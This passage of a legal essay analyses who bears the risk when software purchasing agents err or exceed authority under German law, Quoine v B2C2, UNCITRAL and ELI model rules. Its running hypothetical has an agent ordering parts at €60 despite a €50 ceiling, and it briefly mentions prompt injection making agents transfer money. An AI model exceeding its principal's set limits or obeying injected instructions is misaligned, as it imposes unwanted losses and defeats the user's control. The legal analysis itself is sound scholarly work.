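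They also repeat Teubner's argument from equal treatment with human helpers. Auer had already replied that the comparison fails because a principal can threaten a human helper with a claim for reimbursement, but such a threat has no effect on software. This reply is less convincing than her general point about accidents, because German labour law already protects employees from such claims if they were only slightly negligent, and the customer can still sue the employer under § 278. Auer shows that some losses may properly go uncompensated, but she does not explain why the loss should shift to the customer when the supplier replaces a person with a machine.

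That is a good reason to extend liability, but a weaker reason to create a legal status. The legislature could make businesses liable for their software agents as they are for their employees, and courts might apply § 278 by analogy, although Teubner thinks the analogy presupposes legal capacity. Either way, the argument does not settle who made the declaration when the machine builder ordered the parts.

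Teubner and Auer both oppose a special strict liability regime for software at present. Teubner says strict liability is designed for the lawful operation of dangerous things, such as railways, where a causal process goes wrong, whereas the danger with software agents lies in wrong decisions. Strict liability also usually excludes purely financial loss, which is the typical result of bad investment advice. Auer disputes that the two kinds of risk differ in principle. She thinks the technology is too unsettled for new liability statutes or new kinds of legal person.

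### The e-person

Critics of legal status for software often have the e-person in mind, which is a much larger proposal than partial legal capacity. In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, eventually creating a special legal status for robots, so that at least the most sophisticated autonomous ones could be "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. One version, which *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* attributes to a writer named Beck, would enter every machine in a public register. Manufacturers and users would have to provide the machine's capital before its public use, and people dealing with it could look up how much it was liable for.

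The proposal drew strong opposition, including an open letter against the Parliament's plan. The Parliament later dropped the idea. In 2022 the German Jurists' Conference (Deutscher Juristentag), a congress of lawyers that votes on proposals for law reform, unanimously rejected it.

Teubner had ruled out full personification in 2018, and he and Beckers agree with the critics about present uses, in which software agents pursue the interests of the people and companies that use them. An e-person's capital would lie idle, and if liability were limited to that capital, programmers, manufacturers and users would not have to pay the rest of a claim. Compulsory insurance would pay only up to its limit. A purchasing agent with partial legal capacity needs no capital, because the machine builder owes the price. The 2022 vote was therefore not a vote on Teubner's proposal, although someone who objects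 to any legal capacity for software will reject both the e-person and partial legal capacity.

Beckers and Teubner would reconsider their position if algorithms began to act as "digital entrepreneurs", which seek their own profit and pay for their own computing power. In *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* they treat this as hypothetical, relying on work Carla Reyes published in 2021. Even the two most automated organisations they cite from the empirical research, Plantoid and Metronome, needed some human action.

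## 2018 to 2026: when the agent errs or exceeds its authority

When the machine builder's software agent orders 100 parts at €48 each, the tool view and Teubner's view lead to the same contract, but their results can differ when something goes wrong. A technical fault might turn €48 into €480, the agent might misjudge the market while staying within its limits, or it might pay €60 despite the machine builder's €50 ceiling.

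### A price of €480

Suppose for the moment that there is no ceiling. The agent settles on €48, but a fault in the software that writes the order changes the price to €480. If the supplier has just quoted €48, it must realise what the order means, and a court will interpret the order as one at €48. The machine builder has a contract for €48,000 only if the supplier has no reason to notice the fault, for instance because the part is made to order and €480 is a plausible price.

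The machine builder can escape the contract by avoiding its declaration, which cancels the contract from the start. § 119 BGB allows this if a person was mistaken about what their declaration meant or did not want to make a declaration with that content, as when someone mistypes a figure. § 120 gives the same right if the person or facilities used to transmit a declaration transmit it incorrectly. The machine builder must act without undue delay after discovering the mistake, and under § 122 it must compensate the supplier for what it lost by relying on the declaration. If the supplier has bought special steel for €3,000 and cannot use it elsewhere, the machine builder has to pay for it, though never more than the supplier would have gained from a valid contract. The machine builder owes nothing if the supplier knew of the mistake or should have known.

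The Federal Court of Justice applied these rules to a laptop sold online in its judgment of 26 January 2005 (VIII ZR 79/04). An employee of the seller had set the price at €2,650 and entered it in the company's inventory system. Software copied the entry to the website's product database, where it appeared as €245. A customer ordered the laptop at that price, and the seller's system confirmed the order automatically. The seller delivered the laptop, then avoided the contract and demanded it back. The court agreed with the seller. The price on the website was only an invitation to make an offer, but the error still affected the seller's acceptance. The court treated a correct entry garbled by software the same way as a price mistyped by the seller.

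The legal scholar Ackermann (2013) criticises this decision as a disguised attribution of someone else's mistake. Under § 119, the person making the declaration must be the one who made the mistake, but in a business that divides up its work, it is often a helper who made it.

The law of representation expressly provides in § 166 that where a mistake or someone's knowledge affects the legal consequences of a declaration, the representative's mistake or knowledge counts, not the principal's. On Teubner's view, a court could therefore compare the €48 the agent had settled on with the €480 in the order. The machine builder would still avoid the contract and compensate the supplier, so the outcome is the same as under the tool view. Teubner's explanation is simpler, provided that someone can establish what price the agent had settled on. A program that records its chosen price before it writes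 the order leaves evidence of this, but one that generates the whole order in one step may leave the court nothing to compare with the €480.

### Bad bargains and misunderstandings

Suppose the agent expects a shortage and buys 100 parts at €49, and a week later the price falls to €35. The order meant what the agent took it to mean, so there is no mistake about its content. § 119 also covers mistakes about important characteristics of the goods, but German courts do not treat the price or market value as one of these. A human buyer who misread the market would bind his employer in the same way. On both views, the machine builder bears the €1,400 loss itself, unless the software was defective and it has a claim against the provider.

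Teubner's view and the tool view lead to different results when the agent misunderstands a term. Suppose a supplier quotes a price in dollars, and the agent reads it as Canadian dollars although the context shows that it is in US dollars. A human buyer who made this error would be mistaken about the meaning of his order, and his employer could avoid the order. Teubner can reach the same result through § 166, because the agent processed the price in the wrong currency. On the tool view, however, the machine builder made the declaration, and nobody there had any belief about the currency.

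The careful version of the tool view depends on the company having accepted in advance whatever the program ordered within its settings. The broader this acceptance is, the harder it is to call a particular order a mistake, though a court could still say that the company never wanted to pay in US dollars. Supporters of the tool view can limit this acceptance to orders free from such errors, but they then have to examine how the program arrived at the order, much as Teubner would.

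### Whose knowledge counts

A court may also need to know whether the party that profits from a mistake knew of it. This question arose in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side cut the exchange off from outside market prices. Its system misclassified some customers as having too little collateral and bought ether on their behalf to close their positions. The seller was B2C2, whose program used a fallback price of about ten bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

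Quoine argued that the customers' contracts with B2C2 were void for unilateral mistake. In Singapore, as in other common-law countries, this defence depends on what the other party knew, and nobody at B2C2 had been aware of the trades when they took place. Four of the five appeal judges looked instead at the programmer's knowledge. They asked whether he knew or should have known that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the program's offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of this. According to *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, a summary by the law firm WongPartnership, the trial court had considered only his state of mind when he wrote the software, whereas the appeal judges considered the whole period until the contract. The majority found no such knowledge, so the contracts stood and Quoine was liable for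 reversing them. Jonathan Mance dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades.

Looking to the programmer's knowledge makes sense for the software in this case, which was deterministic: the same input always produced the same output. B2C2's programmer had also chosen the fallback price himself. This approach works badly for a software agent that meets Teubner's third condition, because a programmer who cannot predict an offer will hardly ever know that it exploits a mistake. A trader could therefore benefit from using less predictable software.

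On Teubner's view, a German court would consider what information the agent had when it made the contract. If the supplier's own sales agent accepts an order at €480 after processing a dozen recent sales of the same part at €48, it had enough information to detect the error. § 166 also prevents a principal who gives specific instructions from relying on the representative's ignorance of something the principal knew. The machine builder could not, for example, spot a misprint in a price list, instruct its agent to buy at that price, and then plead the agent's ignorance.

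This is a bigger advantage over a test that depends only on the programmer than over the tool view as a whole, because German courts already hold companies responsible for some information in their files that they should have consulted. The courts could treat the agent's data as part of those files.

### Paying €60 with a ceiling of €50

In the last example, the software works as its developer intended. The agent weights quick delivery heavily and orders 100 parts at €60 each, although the machine builder has entered a ceiling of €50. The supplier cannot see the ceiling and accepts the order.

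On the tool view, the machine builder has ordered the parts and owes €6,000, which is €1,000 more than it wanted to spend. Its ceiling is a private setting, so it does not change what the order means to the supplier. The machine builder might try to avoid the contract on the ground that it never wanted to pay more than €50. The laptop case would support this argument if a fault had disabled the ceiling, but supports it less if the agent weighed up the price and delivery time and chose to exceed the ceiling. Even if avoidance succeeds, the supplier can claim its wasted expenses under § 122, so it gets either the price or compensation from a company that can pay.

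Under the rules on representation, the contract also binds the machine builder if the ceiling is only an internal instruction. If the ceiling limits the agent's authority, the agent has acted as an unauthorised representative, and under § 177 the contract takes effect only if the machine builder ratifies it. The machine builder will probably ratify if the market price has since risen to €65, and will refuse if the price has fallen. The supplier can demand a decision, and two weeks of silence then count as a refusal. Until the machine builder ratifies, a supplier who did not know that the agent lacked authority can also withdraw under § 178.

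When a principal refuses to ratify the contract, § 179 normally makes the representative liable. The other party may choose between performance and damages, though a representative who was unaware of the lack of authority owes only compensation for reliance. The other party has no claim if it knew or should have known that authority was lacking. This liability is a serious risk for a human representative, but a software agent with partial legal capacity has no assets. If the supplier has already spent €1,500 on production, it cannot recover the money from the agent and bears the loss.

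Giving the software agent money would not be enough if a court also applied the comparison with the sixteen-year-old apprentice to liability, because § 179 exempts representatives with limited contractual capacity unless they acted with the consent of their parent or guardian. A supplier may thus already have nobody to sue in some cases. But the exemption exists to protect minors, and there is no comparable reason to protect a purchasing program. An e-person with its own assets could at least pay something, but Teubner rejects this solution for reasons unrelated to excess of authority.

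### Relying on appearances

German law also protects people who reasonably believe that a representative has authority. If a principal has told the other party that a representative has authority, § 171 generally lets that party rely on the notice. Courts have added two further grounds. A principal who knowingly lets somebody act as a representative is bound if the other party takes this as a sign of authority. The same is true of a principal who does not know but, with due care, could have noticed and stopped it. This second ground, apparent authority in the narrow sense (Anscheinsvollmacht), usually requires conduct over some time. A supplier cannot succeed on any of these grounds if it knew or should have known that the authority was missing.

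If the agent has already bought parts at €58 and €60 several times and the machine builder has paid every invoice, the supplier has a good case. The case is harder to make for a first purchase. The supplier could argue that the machine builder gave notice of a general authority when it connected the agent to the supplier's ordering system and mentioned no ceiling. It might also claim its wasted expenses on the separate ground that the machine builder was careless in setting up the program.

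The practical difference between the two views depends largely on how readily courts accept that an agent appeared to have authority. If connecting an agent to a supplier is enough to make its authority appear unlimited, the machine builder has to pay €6,000, as it would on the tool view. If courts require a history of similar purchases, new suppliers bear much of the risk that an order exceeds a limit they cannot see.

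Beckers and Teubner complain that the tool view puts the whole risk of the agent exceeding its authority on the principal. This is largely true of the €60 order, although the principal can sometimes avoid a contract for mistake. The complaint explains why they might want to release the machine builder, but not why the supplier should bear the loss instead. Teubner does not discuss excess of authority in his 2019 summary. It is unclear whether he would leave the loss with the supplier or make the principal compensate the supplier.

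The answer also depends on what replaces a grant of authority to a program. *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* looks for equivalents to such a grant, and there are two obvious candidates. One is configuring the agent and putting it into service. The settings would then define its authority, so any hidden ceiling could defeat a contract. The other is what the company shows its suppliers, for example by giving the agent access to their ordering systems. Hidden ceilings would then be only internal instructions. The second candidate fits better with the separation of authority from instructions, but it gives up most of the relief for principals that makes representation attractive in these cases.

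### Auer's argument from incentives

Auer argues that excess of authority shows why the rules on representation do not suit software. In her view, these rules exist to reduce a conflict of interest between principal and representative. The danger for the principal is that the representative goes beyond what the principal has allowed, rather than that someone else makes the declaration. The carefully graded liability of the unauthorised representative gives people a reason to stay within their authority.

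Software has no such reason, since it does not fear having to pay. A developer could program an agent to take account of a fictional liability on its fictional assets, but Auer finds this pointless because it would be more efficient to program the agent not to exceed its limits. She considers this the only course consistent with the duties of the people involved. She thinks an agent intelligent enough for the problem to arise should have no difficulty following such a rule.

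She is right about a price ceiling. A company can place a simple check between the agent and its suppliers that blocks every order above €50, however unpredictable the agent's reasoning. Other limits are harder to enforce with such a check. If the machine builder tells the agent to buy only from reliable suppliers, or only what production needs, applying the limit requires the kind of judgement the company wanted to delegate.

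Auer's account of § 179 is also incomplete. A representative who did not know that authority was missing must still compensate the other party for its reliance, although the threat of liability does little to influence someone unaware of the problem. The provision also protects the other party's trust, and the supplier needs this protection whether or not anyone can deter the agent. Auer's argument does support making the user pay, because the user can install the check and is more likely to do so if it must honour an order at €60.

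### International rules on unexpected orders

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the UN's commission for international trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to states that December. States may enact it as a whole or adapt it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree how to attribute the actions of an automated system. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and this person cannot avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected. The accompanying guide (UNCITRAL 2025) describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality". The drafters left the word "decision" out of the article on legal recognition so as not to suggest that a system has a will of its own.

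The Model Law therefore supports the tool view on authorship. It leaves the law of agency in place, but its drafters had in mind a person who uses a system on someone else's behalf, not a system that is itself the representative. They also considered a rule on state of mind that would have drawn on the system's design and the circumstances of its use, but left the matter to judges because national requirements vary so much.

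Under Article 8, which is optional, the other party may not rely on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. An order at €480 would meet both conditions if the usual price is €48 and the supplier knows this. The bad bargain at €49 would not, since unfavourable deals are an ordinary risk of trading. The order at €60 probably fails the second condition because the supplier cannot tell from the order that there is a ceiling.

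German law lets the machine builder avoid an order for mistake even when the supplier had no reason to suspect anything, but the builder must then compensate the supplier. Article 8 gives no relief in that situation, although it leaves national rules on mistake untouched. Under both approaches, a hidden ceiling should not by itself deprive an innocent supplier of both the contract and compensation, but applying §§ 177 and 179 to software without modification can have that result.

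Businesses can also divide the risk themselves. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) proposes clauses for framework agreements and trading platforms. It is a working draft dated 28 May 2026, which the European Law Institute has not adopted as its position. The draft offers several definitions of an "unexpected outcome", including one that covers any action that deviates from the parameters the user has set in accordance with the contract. If the machine builder and the supplier combine this definition with the clause that excludes unexpected outcomes from attribution, the order at €60 does not bind the machine builder.

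In some versions of that clause, the machine builder must promptly notify the supplier that it rejects the order. In one, it can accept the order after all, much as a principal can ratify a contract under § 177. The supplier still bears a risk it cannot see, but it has agreed to that risk beforehand and can ask for a better price in return. The draft also offers a clause in which each side guarantees that its settings match the parameters in the contract, which makes hidden ceilings less likely.

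In May 2025, the European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for European law, published its *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*. The rules cover both the supply of a digital assistant and the contracts it helps to conclude. According to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 6 requires suppliers to let consumers confirm or object to transactions, or opt out entirely. Article 22 limits attribution to the consumer when the assistant deviates from reasonable expectations. Unlike Article 8 of the Model Law, this safeguard depends on the assistant's behaviour in the institute's summary, which does not mention what the trader knew.

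At the webinar, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University doubted whether these rules really differ from agency theory, even though they treat digital assistants as tools. She pointed to their "agent-like" features and worried about fairness to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. Her doubt is well founded, because a rule that releases the user when the assistant goes too far works much like a limit on authority. The rules also cover the liability of digital assistant suppliers to third parties. This could give a disappointed trader somebody with money to sue, which § 179 cannot do when the agent is software. Tang feared, however, that some of the liability provisions would overburden suppliers and discourage innovation.

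These are model rules, and Busch (2026) observes in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* that existing EU consumer law provides little specific guidance on an agent that exceeds a spending limit. He also discusses prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads to make it transfer money. The agent's provider may then be more suitable to bear the loss than either party to the transaction, and Busch expects cybersecurity and product liability law to matter alongside contract law. Sellers who want to avoid such risks can also try to keep agents out. *Consumer Agents* (Van Loo 2026) describes how Amazon and other companies are successfully using lawsuits and technical barriers against consumers who shop with AI agents.
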